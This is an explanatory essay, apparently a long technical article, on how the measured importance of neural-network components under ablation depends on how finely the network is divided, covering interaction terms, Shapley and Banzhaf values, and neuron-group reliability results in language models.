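# Does the measured importance of neural network components depend on how finely the network is divided?

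## What does an ablation score measure, and what is a component basis?

Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a neural network contributes to the network's behaviour. They disable the part, run the network again and record how much the error rises. That rise is the part's importance score. The method does not define what counts as a part. In a language model, it can be a whole layer, an attention head inside a layer, or one of several hundred thousand neurons, and the same model can look quite different under each choice. The choice matters because researchers use the scores to say where in a model a behaviour is located, and those claims guide decisions about what to prune or edit.

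GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, favours two-digit endings above 32 when given the text "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, searched for the components responsible among the model's 144 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and its 12 MLP blocks, which process the information at each word separately. They replaced a component's contribution with the one it would have made if the first year had ended in 01, and measured how the prediction changed. They found a circuit (a small set of components that carries out a behaviour) of seven heads and four MLP blocks. When the rest of the model received the altered input, the circuit still kept 89.5% of the original preference for valid years.

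Eleven components out of 156 is a small share, but they include four of the 12 MLP blocks, which hold a third of the model's MLP neurons, more than 12,000. Hanna and colleagues found that in one block, most of the 3,072 neurons made almost no difference to the task. No single neuron could do the comparison, but the ten most important ones, added together, did it roughly. Someone who counts neurons could therefore call the behaviour more localised than the block-level result suggests, because a few neurons account for much of the block's effect, or less localised, because no neuron does the comparison alone and each further neuron sharpens the result.

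### Heads, MLP blocks and neurons

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Researchers call this the residual stream, and it works as a running total. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

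r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads, summed, and m(i) is the output of its MLP block. Because everything enters by addition, an early head's output remains available to every later layer. The model converts the final total into a probability for each possible next token.

An MLP block (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) also produces a sum. Written neuron by neuron, the formula in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) becomes

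MLP(x) = b + h₁(x)w₁ + … + hₙ(x)wₙ.

Each term after the constant b is one neuron's contribution. The neuron's input weights determine its activation hⱼ(x) on an input x. The neuron multiplies the fixed vector wⱼ by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

Some studies use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the block's output rather than a hidden activation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, can score either one and uses the output by default. Arora and colleagues compared the two on a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B and found circuits about 100 times smaller with hidden activations. They suspect this is because the block's nonlinear function acts on each hidden neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a role that individual output coordinates lack.

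Heads can be split too. A head's result is a short vector before it is added to the stream, and *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) treats each coordinate of that vector as an "attention neuron". There is less reason to consider these coordinates natural parts than there is for MLP neurons. If one rotated a head's internal coordinates and undid the rotation in its output weights, the model would compute exactly the same function, but the individual coordinates could receive different scores. The nonlinearity in an MLP prevents this for general rotations of its neurons.

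Dividing a head more finely gives its coordinates, and MLP neurons are parts of an MLP block. No set of MLP neurons makes up a head, so heads and MLP neurons do not lie on one scale from coarse to fine.

### What goes in place of the ablated part

Ablating part of a network always means replacing its activation with another value, because the rest of the network needs some value there to run. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the current input. Four common replacements meet that condition, and they remove different things.

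- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This wipes out the signal about the current input and also the part's average output, which later layers may need as a sort of constant.
- Mean ablation inserts the average activation over a dataset, which keeps that constant and removes the variation around it.
- Resample ablation inserts the activation from another, randomly drawn input. It removes the link to the current input but brings in information about the wrong one.
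- Optimal ablation inserts the constant that makes the ablated model's expected loss as low as possible. Researchers find it by gradient descent. It removes the signal about the current input and does as little other harm as a constant can.

Li and Janson proposed the last of these, optimal ablation, and they argue for it by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the part was supplying. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement itself does, by making later layers treat the input as a different one or by putting them in a state that never arose in training. Every total ablation deletes the same information, so any damage beyond the minimum must be spoofing. Optimal ablation reaches the minimum because a random replacement that is independent of the input amounts to a mixture of constants, and no mixture can do less damage than the best constant in it.

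Li and Janson scored the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the optimal-ablation score was 11.1% of the zero-ablation score, 33.0% of the mean-ablation score and 17.7% of the resampling score. By their reasoning, most of what the older methods measured for a typical component was spoofing rather than lost information. Even the optimal constant may cause some spoofing, since every available value might give later layers false information.

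The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson compared rankings against those from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a minimally altered prompt, as Hanna and colleagues had done. Counterfactual ablation is not total, because the altered prompt still resembles the original. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

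Pochinkov and colleagues saw a similar spread when they ablated a randomly chosen half of the attention coordinates in Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy was 60% before ablation. It fell to 48% when they replaced the coordinates' values with zeros, to 50% when they used means, and to between 18% and 27% when they used activations taken from random or machine-generated text.

A comparison between granularities therefore has to hold the replacement fixed, or at least repeat the test with another one. Li and Subramani (2026) repeated the test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, and their contrast between circuits of heads and blocks and circuits of neurons held under both zero and mean ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar stability in a 32-billion-parameter model. Ablating neurons selected for one domain of tasks damaged performance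 in that domain more than ablating neurons selected for other domains, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a counterfactual value. Some conclusions can therefore hold even when the choice of replacement changes the size of a score several times over.

### The damage function

Call the smallest elements that a study can ablate its units; these are usually neurons or activation coordinates. For any set S of units, let L(S) be the model's average loss on some chosen data while the units in S are ablated and the rest of the network is in place. The damage function is

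v(S) = L(S) − L(∅),

so that v(∅) = 0. A component is a set of units that a researcher ablates together, and its importance score is v of that set. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, work with essentially the same object, a model's output as a function of which subset a researcher has ablated. They also give the useful reminder that ablation does not take a component out of the network; it shifts the activations, and the score records the response to that shift.

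The loss can compare the ablated model's predictions with the correct answers or, as in Li and Janson's work, with the intact model's predictions. In the first case, v can be negative because some ablations improve a model. Studies that use accuracy instead of loss report the fall in accuracy.

The function v is defined on sets of units, so it does not depend on how the units are grouped into components. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible sets S. Even if the units were only the 156 heads and blocks of GPT-2 small, v would have about 9 × 10⁴⁶ values, and a ranking of single components would include only 156 of them. A ranking based on a different grouping includes different values of the same function. In general, one cannot calculate a group's score from the scores of its members and has to measure it by ablating the whole group.

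With resampling or optimal constants, regrouping the units can change the intervention as well as the list of components. Zeros and dataset means give each unit the same replacement whether it is ablated alone or in a group. Resampling does this only if the study draws the replacements carefully. If all of a head's coordinates come from one other input, they still fit together, but if each comes from a different input, they may not. Optimal constants depend on the whole ablated set, so researchers have to fit them again for each set.

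Fine and coarse studies can also differ in how they obtain their scores, because a finer division leaves more components to measure. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, because they treat the same neuron at each token position as a separate node. Measuring them all directly would take one run of the model per node, so researchers who work at this level usually estimate the scores from gradients first. A coarse study and a fine one may then disagree because the fine one estimated scores that the coarse one measured.

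### Partitions, refinements and coverage

A component basis is the full list of components into which a study divides a network, and its granularity is how fine that division is. A basis is a partition if every unit belongs to exactly one component. Partition A is a refinement of partition B if every component of A lies inside a single component of B, and B is then a coarsening of A. A basis's coverage is the set of units it includes.

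Take a miniature network with two heads, A and B, of three coordinates each:

| Component basis | Relation to the division into heads |
|---|---|
| {a1, a2, a3}, {b1, b2, b3} | The heads themselves |
| {a1, a2}, {a3}, {b1}, {b2, b3} | A refinement: each piece belongs to one head |
| {a1, a2, b1}, {a3, b2, b3} | Not nested: the same number and size of components, but they cut across the heads |
| {a1}, {a2}, {a3} | Finer, but with narrower coverage: head B is missing, so this is no partition of the network |

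Li and Subramani's study is a real example of the last row. At the coarser of their two levels, they score attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a total of 234 components in Gemma 2 2B. At the finer level, they score 239,616 MLP neurons and no heads. Any difference between the levels could come from the finer division or from the missing heads. A basis that keeps each head whole and splits only the MLP blocks would be a true refinement. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, uses such a mix of components.

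### Four claims that granularity may affect

"The scores depend on granularity" can mean several things, which the miniature network helps to distinguish. Suppose that the damage from ablating several of its coordinates together is the sum of their individual scores, which are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in head A and 0.5, 0 and 0 in head B.

Dividing the heads into coordinates changes the size of the scores. Head A scores 0.6, but none of its coordinates scores more than 0.3. The ranking changes too, because head A scores higher than head B, but the highest-scoring coordinate, b1, is in head B. Concentration, the share of total importance that a given fraction of the components holds, rises. The top half of the heads (one of two) holds 55% of the total, while the top half of the coordinates (three of six) holds 91%. The division can also change whether a component looks specific to one task. If a second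 task depends on b2 alone, ablating head B damages both tasks, so the head looks general-purpose, while b1 and b2 each look specific to one task.

Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support another. Arora and colleagues' finding about hidden activations and outputs concerns concentration, while the main contrast in Li and Subramani concerns specificity. Li and Subramani measured specificity as the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating other tasks' circuits. With one common method of selecting circuits, this difference was 0.7 percentage points for circuits of heads and blocks and 29.4 points for circuits of neurons.

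In the miniature network, all four shifts come only from how the effects are grouped and counted, because the effects add exactly and there is no measurement error. In real networks, units interact, so ablating a group can do more or less damage than the sum from ablating each member alone. Shapley values are meant to handle this by dividing a joint effect among its contributors. Noise also makes scores depend on how finely the network is divided, because it affects the smallest components most. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.059 between single-neuron scores from two halves of the same data, against 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons. Component bases also differ in the size and number of their components. Ablating a block of 3,072 neurons usually disturbs a network more than ablating one neuron, whatever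 either computes, so a fair comparison needs a control disturbance of matching size.

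## Why can splitting or merging components change their scores?

In the miniature network, the units' effects add, so regrouping the units only divides the same total damage differently among components. In a real network, the damage from ablating one unit can depend on whether another is still working. A component's score then includes the dependencies among its own units but not those that cross its boundary, so splitting or merging components changes which dependencies each score includes.

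### Interaction terms

For two units, one can write the dependency as a correction to the sum:

v({1,2}) = v({1}) + v({2}) + m({1,2}).

The term m({1,2}) is the difference between the damage from ablating both units and the sum of their separate scores. It can be positive, negative or zero. Larger sets have terms of their own. For a single unit, m({i}) is just its score, v({i}). For a larger set T, m(T) is what remains of v(T) after subtracting the terms of all the smaller sets inside it:

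m(T) = v(T) − Σ m(R), summed over the non-empty sets R inside T, except T itself.

Rearranging this gives a formula for the score of any set of units:

v(S) = Σ m(T), summed over all non-empty T ⊆ S.

The formula holds for every function v with v(∅) = 0, so it requires no assumptions about how the network works. It comes from cooperative game theory, where the units are players and v(S) is what a coalition S can earn together. Casajus and Takeng (2024) give it in this form in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value* and call its terms Harsanyi dividends, the field's name for them.

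Now take a group G. The one-unit terms in its sum are the scores of its members, so subtracting them leaves the additivity gap:

v(G) − Σ v({i}) = Σ m(T), where the first sum covers the units i in G and the second covers the sets T ⊆ G with two or more units.

The same reasoning applies when a researcher splits a block of neurons into smaller blocks. The original block's score differs from the sum of the smaller blocks' scores by the interactions within the original block that span more than one smaller block.

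Scores add up under every possible grouping only if all interactions of two or more units are zero. If any are non-zero, let T be a smallest set of units with such an interaction. All other interactions inside T are zero, so the additivity gap for T is m(T), which is non-zero. Finding no gap in one group is much weaker evidence that interactions are absent, because they can cancel. For example, if m({1,2}) is 1, m({1,3}) is −1 and the other interactions are zero, the group {1,2,3} has no gap, although the pairs {1,2} and {1,3} do.

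A real network has too many of these terms to list, but they show exactly which interactions enter or leave a score when the division changes.

### A toy layer of eight neurons

Suppose that a layer has eight neurons and that the damage from ablating a set S is

- 4 if S contains both neuron 1 and neuron 2,
- plus 2 if S contains neuron 3,
- plus 1 if S contains neuron 5,
- minus 1 if S contains neuron 6, whose removal improves the model.

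Neurons 4, 7 and 8 do nothing, and the only interaction is m({1,2}) = 4. Here are the scores under three divisions:

| Division | Scores, in order | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, 1 to 8 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0 | Neuron 3 | 2 |
| (1 2), (3 4), (5 6), (7 8) | 4, 2, 0, 0 | Pair (1 2) | 6 |
| (1 3), (2 4), (5 7), (6 8) | 2, 0, 1, −1 | Pair (1 3) | 2 |

Ablating the whole layer gives a score of 6. The single-neuron scores add up to only a third of that, and neuron 3 has the highest. With the first set of pairs, neurons 1 and 2 seem most important, and the pair (5 6) seems useless. With the second set, the pair (1 3) scores highest, but its score is due entirely to neuron 3, and neuron 2 belongs to a pair that scores zero.

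The two sets of pairs have the same number of components, all the same size, so granularity in the sense of block size cannot explain why they lead to different conclusions. The difference comes from whether neurons 1 and 2 share a component. Only 15 of the 105 ways to pair up eight neurons put them together, so a researcher who chose a pairing at random would miss the layer's largest effect six times out of seven.

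Each of these scores is a correct value of v for the set that the researcher ablated. The zero for neuron 2 therefore doesn't account for everything that neuron 2 does.

### Backup, overlap and cancellation

Neurons 1 and 2 are an example of backup: either can compensate for losing the other, so the damage appears only when both are removed, and the additivity gap is positive. The opposite relation is overlap. If two neurons each score 3 and the pair also scores 3, removing either one already does all the damage, and the gap is −3. Overlap should occur when one neuron computes something and another passes it on, because removing either one has the same result.

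Components in a transformer can interact because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the residual stream, where heads and MLP blocks add their outputs. For example, a later neuron might switch on when its input reaches 1. If two earlier neurons each supply 1, removing either leaves the later neuron on, but removing both switches it off, which is backup. If each supplies 0.5, removing either one switches it off, which is overlap. The two cases have the same connections and differ only in how much each earlier neuron contributes.

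Two components can cancel without interacting. Neurons 5 and 6 score 1 and −1, and the pair scores 0 because the two effects add. Merging components can therefore hide cancellation, since removing them together measures only their net effect. A fine division can miss backup because it never removes both parts together.

Whether two units interact also depends on how a study measures damage. Suppose the correct answer leads the next-best one by 1.5 points in a model's raw output, and two neurons each contribute 1 point of that lead. Ablating either neuron leaves the answer correct, but ablating both makes it wrong, so the neurons appear redundant when damage is measured by accuracy. The lead itself falls by 1 point when either neuron is ablated and by 2 points when both are, which shows no interaction. Two studies that divide a network identically could therefore report different additivity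 gaps because one measured accuracy and the other measured the lead.

Papers often use "redundancy" for both backup and overlap, but the two produce gaps of opposite sign, so the sign shows which one a paper has found. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, use the word for backup. They ablated neurons cumulatively in small image classifiers because removing single neurons often had a negligible effect, and they report that cumulative ablation often does more damage than the sum of the single effects. Other authors may use the word for overlap, where two components' individual scores count the same damage twice.

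But the sign of an interaction depends on whether units are removed or restored. The function v starts with the intact network and measures the damage as units are removed. One could instead start with neurons 1 and 2 both missing and measure how much performance returns. Restoring either one recovers 4, and restoring the other as well recovers nothing more, so the interaction in the same pair is −4 instead of +4.

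### Why gradient estimates always add up

In attribution patching, a common way of estimating scores from gradients, the estimate for unit i is

estimate(i) = (∂L/∂aᵢ) × (aᵢ′ − aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the unit's activation in the intact network and aᵢ′ is the value that an ablation would put in its place. The derivative is the slope of the loss at the intact activations. This is a first-order approximation: it assumes that the loss continues along a straight line all the way to the ablated value. For a group, the same approximation gives the sum of the members' estimates.

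The estimated additivity gap is therefore zero for every group in every network. The gradient scores of a head's coordinates add up to the head's gradient score even when the coordinates can compensate for one another's removal, so this match is no evidence that they work independently.

Suppose we can ablate neurons in the toy layer gradually, with d = 0 for an intact neuron and d = 1 for a fully ablated one, and that neurons 1 and 2 add 4 × d₁ × d₂ to the loss. With both neurons intact, changing either d₁ or d₂ alone has no effect, so both slopes are zero. This is correct for each neuron alone, but the gradient estimate for the pair is then also zero instead of 4. For the overlapping neurons above, the loss could be 3d₁ + 3d₂ − 3d₁d₂. The gradient correctly gives 3 for each neuron, but it gives 6 for the pair, which is twice the true value. An accurate estimate for the pair requires the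 mixed second derivative or an actual ablation of both neurons.

In real networks, the loss can curve between a unit's intact and ablated values, so gradient estimates for single units may be wrong too. When gradient scores for neurons don't match the measured score for the block that contains them, the single-neuron estimates may be inaccurate, or the neurons may interact. Ablating a sample of the neurons one at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

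### Do Shapley values remove the dependence?

If the trouble is that interactions belong to no single unit, one response is to divide them up. The Shapley value does this by imagining that someone ablates the units one after another in random order. A unit's value is the average extra damage at the moment of its removal. In terms of interactions, Casajus and Takeng's formula is

Shapley value of i = Σ m(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i,

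where |T| is the number of units in T. Each interaction is split equally among the units that take part in it.

In the toy layer, the neurons' Shapley values are 2, 2, 2, 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0. They add up to 6, the full damage from losing the layer, and neurons 1 and 2 now tie with neuron 3. Grouping also no longer affects the scores. When pairs of neurons are the players, the pairs (1 2) and (1 3) each get 4 and the pair (2 4) gets 2, which are the sums of the individual neurons' values.

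This works only because no interaction in the toy layer involves more than two neurons. Suppose three units have a single interaction, m({1,2,3}) = 1, so that damage appears only when all three are removed. Each unit has a Shapley value of 1/3. Merging units 1 and 2 leaves two components, each with a Shapley value of 1/2. The merged component's value is therefore less than the 2/3 its two units had in total.

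Suppose an interaction involves k members of a group and r players outside it. The group's share is k/(k + r) before the merger and 1/(1 + r) afterwards. These shares are equal if k = 1 or r = 0. Merging can therefore change the group's total value only if some interaction joins two or more of its members to an outsider. If there are several such interactions, their effects may cancel.

The merger also changes the value of unit 3, from 1/3 to 1/2, even though unit 3 is not part of the merger. Ordinary ablation scores don't change in this way, because v({3}) is the same however one divides the rest of the network. With Shapley values, an attention head could become more or less important because a researcher split the MLP blocks into neurons. The method makes the scores add up to the total, but it also makes each score depend on the whole component basis.

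Splitting can lower a component's value as well as raise it. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a model with input features A and B, then add a feature C that is always identical to B. The new model makes the same predictions on all realistic inputs, but the Shapley values of both A and B can change. Suppose the prediction depends on knowing A and B together, and neither is useful alone. Without the copy, each gets 1/2. With it, A gets 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. Dividing B into interchangeable copies therefore lowers its total, whereas in the earlier example, dividing a component into parts that were all necessary raised its total. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures for a sensitive feature if only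 one of them counted a perfect proxy for that feature as a separate player.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is another average of a unit's extra damage. It gives equal weight to every possible set of other ablated units, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every possible size of that set. This changes the denominators:

Banzhaf value of i = Σ m(T)/2^(|T|−1), summed over all sets T that contain i.

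The Banzhaf value seems well suited here because when two players merge, the merged player's value is exactly the sum of their separate values. Each player in an interaction of t players gets 1/2^(t−1) of its size. If two of them merge, the interaction has one fewer player, so the merged player gets 1/2^(t−2), which is twice as much. Shares of interactions that involve only one of the two do not change. Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, used this merging property to characterise the value. As Casajus and Takeng state Lehrer's theorem, the Banzhaf value is the only rule that has this property and also gives the standard answer for two players, in which each gets its own score plus half of the interaction.

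Merging two units preserves their total Banzhaf value, but merging three may not. If the only nonzero interaction is m({1,2,3}) = 1, each unit has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, for a total of 3/4, but merging all three gives one component with a value of 1. In general, merging k units multiplies their combined share of an interaction involving all of them by 2^(k−1)/k. This factor is 1 for k = 2, 4/3 for k = 3 and about 51 for k = 10, so the change quickly becomes a serious problem for blocks of neurons.

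Merging three units can change their combined Banzhaf value, even though merging any two preserves theirs, because the first merger changes the third unit's value. Joining units 1 and 2 gives a component worth 1/2, the sum of their values, but it also raises unit 3 from 1/4 to 1/2. The second merger then adds 1/2 and 1/2 to give 1. A component's Banzhaf value, like its Shapley value, can therefore depend on how a researcher divides the rest of the network. Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values are not guaranteed to add up to the total damage, as Casajus, Kohl and Näther (2013) note in their lecture slides, *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*.

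### Two repairs from data valuation

Researchers in data valuation have studied this problem in more detail because payments could depend on it. They divide the credit for a trained model's performance among the people or companies who supplied its training data. If each supplier is paid according to its Shapley value, a company may be able to increase its payment by registering its data under several names.

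Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack and prove that it pays on average under a certain condition. If U(s) is the expected performance with s data points, the condition is

U(s+3) − 3U(s+2) + 3U(s+1) − U(s) > 0.

For three interchangeable data points and s = 0, the left side is the three-way interaction m({1,2,3}), so the result is closely related to the three-unit example, in which splitting raised the components' total score because of a positive interaction with an outside unit. The result does not directly apply to neural network components, because the proof treats data points as random draws from one distribution, while neurons in a trained network have particular roles.

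Lee and colleagues also show how much grouping can matter in practice. They trained a model to predict diabetes progression in 442 people and calculated the value of different groups' data under seven ways of dividing the people by sex, age and body mass index. Each of the three age groups was the most valuable under at least one division.

They calculate the Shapley value of every data point and add these up within each group. They prove that this is the only rule that meets five conditions. Three are standard: data that never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable groups get equal values, and a group's value under the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its values under each. A fourth, efficiency, requires the values to add up to the total. The fifth, faithfulness, requires a group's value to stay the same when the rest of the data is regrouped. An ordinary ablation score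 v(G) meets all of these except efficiency, so the Shapley method is only needed if the scores must add up to the total.

In the diabetes example, the new rule ranked the youngest group first under every division. It has two drawbacks. The first is that it takes more computation, because the value of each group now depends on the Shapley values of its smallest parts. If these are estimated separately, the number of performance evaluations grows roughly with the square of the number of data points. Lee and colleagues have a faster method whose computation grows only slightly faster than the number of points, but it assumes that the effect of any one point shrinks as the dataset grows.

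The other drawback is that the rule needs a fixed smallest unit. A data point is a fairly natural choice. In a network, MLP neurons might work, but the coordinates inside an attention head are a worse choice. Rotating these coordinates would leave the head's own ablation score unchanged, but it could change the sum of their Shapley values, because that sum includes shares of interactions between single coordinates and the rest of the network. The scores would then still depend on how the network is divided, but at a lower level.

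Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, start from the same jump from 1/2 to 2/3 and prove that no rule can both give every registered name its exact Shapley value and guarantee that no supplier gains by splitting. In a simulated market with eight suppliers, splitting one supplier's data among three names multiplied its Shapley payment by 1.60 on average. The same split multiplied its Banzhaf payment by 0.93. This fits the theory, since in their simplest case Banzhaf payments stay the same after a split into two and fall after a split into three or more.

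Burnat and Davidson's repair merges the registered names or data that appear to belong together and calculates values for the resulting clusters, whereas Lee and colleagues' goes down to the smallest units. When ownership was known, merging eliminated the supplier's gain from a three-way split. When the only evidence was a record of where each example came from, or how similar the examples were, the supplier still gained by a factor of 1.61, since the separate parts of a dataset need not resemble each other. A loose similarity threshold raised the gain to a factor of 1.84 because it put unrelated suppliers into the same cluster. The method also requires a lot of computation when most examples are unique and there is little to merge.

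The need for such evidence is the main obstacle for neural networks. A dataset divided among shell companies has a true owner, even if the owner is hard to identify. Nobody has a comparable record of which neurons belong together, and researchers often run ablations to find that out.

### Averaging over random ablations

Both averaging ideas have already been applied to networks. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated Shapley values for the "neurons" of Inception-v3, an image classifier. These are the network's 17,216 whole convolution filters, each of which detects one pattern across the entire image. The paper measured accuracy with some filters mean-ablated and scored each filter by how much accuracy it added, on average, to the others. Averaging the accuracy gained by restoring a filter gives the same Shapley values as averaging the accuracy lost by removing it, because reversing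 a random order of removal gives a random order of restoration.

Ghorbani and Zou estimated these averages from a sample of random orders. They stopped following an order once the network had lost nearly all its accuracy, and they concentrated further samples on filters that might belong to the top 100. In a smaller network, concentrating the samples this way cut the number needed from around 100,000 per filter to fewer than 10,000 for most filters.

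Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. This is good evidence that the method finds filters that matter together. It also suggests that Lee and colleagues' faster algorithm may not suit networks, since a handful of units among thousands can have a very large effect. But the experiment used filters as the players, so it does not show what would happen to their values if one treated each image position separately or grouped the filters into layers.

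Shah and colleagues took a different approach with their method COAR, which stands for component attribution via regression. For each input, they ablated many random subsets of components, recorded how far the correct answer led the best wrong one, and fitted a linear model that predicts this lead from the list of components still in place. Each component's coefficient is its score. They did this for three image classifiers:

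| Network | Components | Share ablated each time | Random ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues then tested the scores on new random ablations. COAR's predictions correlated better with the measured results than those of four other methods, including single ablations and a gradient estimate similar to attribution patching. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is the wrong form for a network whose components interact heavily, and they treat its success as an empirical finding.

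These methods differ in how much of the rest of the network is missing when the researcher measures a unit's effect. Suppose that every other unit is missing with probability p, independently of the rest. An interaction of t units adds to the measured effect only if the other t − 1 units are missing, which happens with probability p^(t−1). Single ablation uses p = 0, the Banzhaf value uses p = 1/2, and the Shapley value averages over all p from 0 to 1. Casajus and colleagues give equivalent theorems for the Banzhaf and Shapley values, which they trace to work by Guillermo Owen in the 1970s. For a regression like COAR, p is approximately the share of components the researcher chose to ablate.

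| Method | Other units missing | Weight of an interaction of t units | Score of neuron 1 in the toy layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | None | 0 if t is 2 or more | 0 |
| Regression on random ablations | For example, 10% | 0.1^(t−1) | 0.4 |
| Banzhaf value | 50% | 0.5^(t−1) | 2 |
| Shapley value | All shares equally | 1/t | 2 |

A regression at 10% gives neurons 1 and 2 scores of 0.4 each, or 0.8 together. Merging them into a single component and repeating the regression gives the pair a score of 4. The regression is therefore more sensitive to backup than single ablation is, but its scores still depend heavily on how the network is divided. Because the regression is linear, its prediction for a group is always the sum of its predictions for the members, as with gradient estimates.

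A high correlation on random ablations also doesn't rule out large prediction errors for particular groups. When a study ablates 5% of the components at random, both members of a given pair are missing in only about one run in 400, so a badly wrong prediction for that pair hardly affects the overall result. The random samples from the vision transformer scattered the missing rows across the network, so they would almost never remove all the rows of one head while leaving most other rows in place. Measuring the effect of removing a whole head would therefore require ablating it directly.

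## What happens when neurons, heads or features are ablated in groups?

Experiments that ablate parts of trained networks both singly and together have found positive additivity gaps, where the joint effect is larger than the sum of the individual effects (backup), and negative ones, where it is smaller (overlap). One study found both in the same 30 attention heads.

### Groups of neurons in a reasoning model

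Himanshu Mishra ran the most detailed test on neurons, in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*. The test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and has 8,960 MLP neurons in each layer, or 250,880 in total. Mishra ablated groups of G neurons and measured the rise in loss on the model's own written solutions to school maths problems. The score covers the reasoning but not the final answer, because a solution usually states its answer before the place reserved for it. By then the model predicts the answer almost perfectly, so the loss there carries almost no signal.

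Ablating a single neuron changed the loss by a median of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, about a quarter of the measurement floor of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. Mishra found this floor by making a sham change about as small as the rounding errors in the model's arithmetic.

Mishra also scored the groups separately on two halves of the data and compared the rankings. Their agreement, called split-half reliability, is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are noise.

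| Neurons in a group | Measured reliability | Expected if r = 0.059 | Expected if r = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −0.366 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.367 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

(The last two columns come from a formula explained below, not from Mishra's paper.) Reliability stayed above 0.8 for groups larger than 100 neurons. The typical group effect also rose above the measurement floor at about 100 neurons. Mishra concludes that importance for reasoning cannot be located more finely than this, and advises researchers to score either groups of at least 100 neurons or larger components such as heads.

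### Would reliability rise with group size anyway?

Larger groups can give more reproducible scores even if the neurons in them have nothing to do with one another. Suppose that the neurons' effects are independent and add up, and that each ablation run has the same amount of random error however many neurons it removes. Scores for random groups of G neurons then have G times as much real variance as scores for single neurons, but no more noise. If r is the reliability for single neurons, the reliability for groups is

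Gr / (1 + (G − 1)r).

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a longer test will be. Mishra does not make this comparison. It is only approximate, because the formula describes ordinary correlations and the measured values are rank correlations.

With r = 0.059, the formula gives 0.65 for groups of 30 and 0.86 for groups of 100. Both measured values are lower and closer to what r = 0.03 gives, though 0.03 and 0.059 can hardly be distinguished with these data. If each correlation is based on about 50 groups, its standard error is around 0.14. The value of −0.366 for groups of three fits neither r. True reliability cannot be negative, so either the estimate is based on very few groups or something in the procedure produced a negative correlation between the two halves.

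The rise in reliability is therefore weak evidence that importance belongs to groups of neurons. The group size of 100 isn't special either. By the formula, reliability reaches 0.7, the threshold Mishra used, at 37 neurons if r = 0.059 and at about 75 if r = 0.03. Better measurements would reduce the group size needed. If four times as much text halved the random error, it would fall to about a quarter. More precise arithmetic might also reduce it, since Mishra ran the model in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

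The assumption of constant error matters because some of the error comes from the choice of maths problems, and a neuron may matter for one problem but not the next. If this were the only error and it varied independently between neurons, it would grow with the group as fast as the real variance does, and reliability would not rise. The measured rise is therefore mainly evidence about the noise. Either much of the noise is the same size however many neurons are ablated, as rounding error might be, or the neurons interact.

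Another of Mishra's results suggests that neuron scores are not all noise. Ablating the top 1% of neurons (about 2,500) raised the loss on the reasoning by 0.70, while ablating random groups of 1% to 10% of the neurons raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. Probably a small minority of neurons have a large effect on this task and most have almost no measurable effect. A random sample would then consist mostly of neurons whose order is noise, even though the ranking is informative at the top.

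### Do the neurons' effects cancel?

Mishra then ablated 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared each group's effect on the loss with the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Ablating the group raised the loss in 45 of the 50 cases. The sum was negative in all 50, meaning that removing a single neuron lowered the loss on average, so the signs disagreed 90% of the time. The sum was also typically about ten times as large in magnitude as the group effect.

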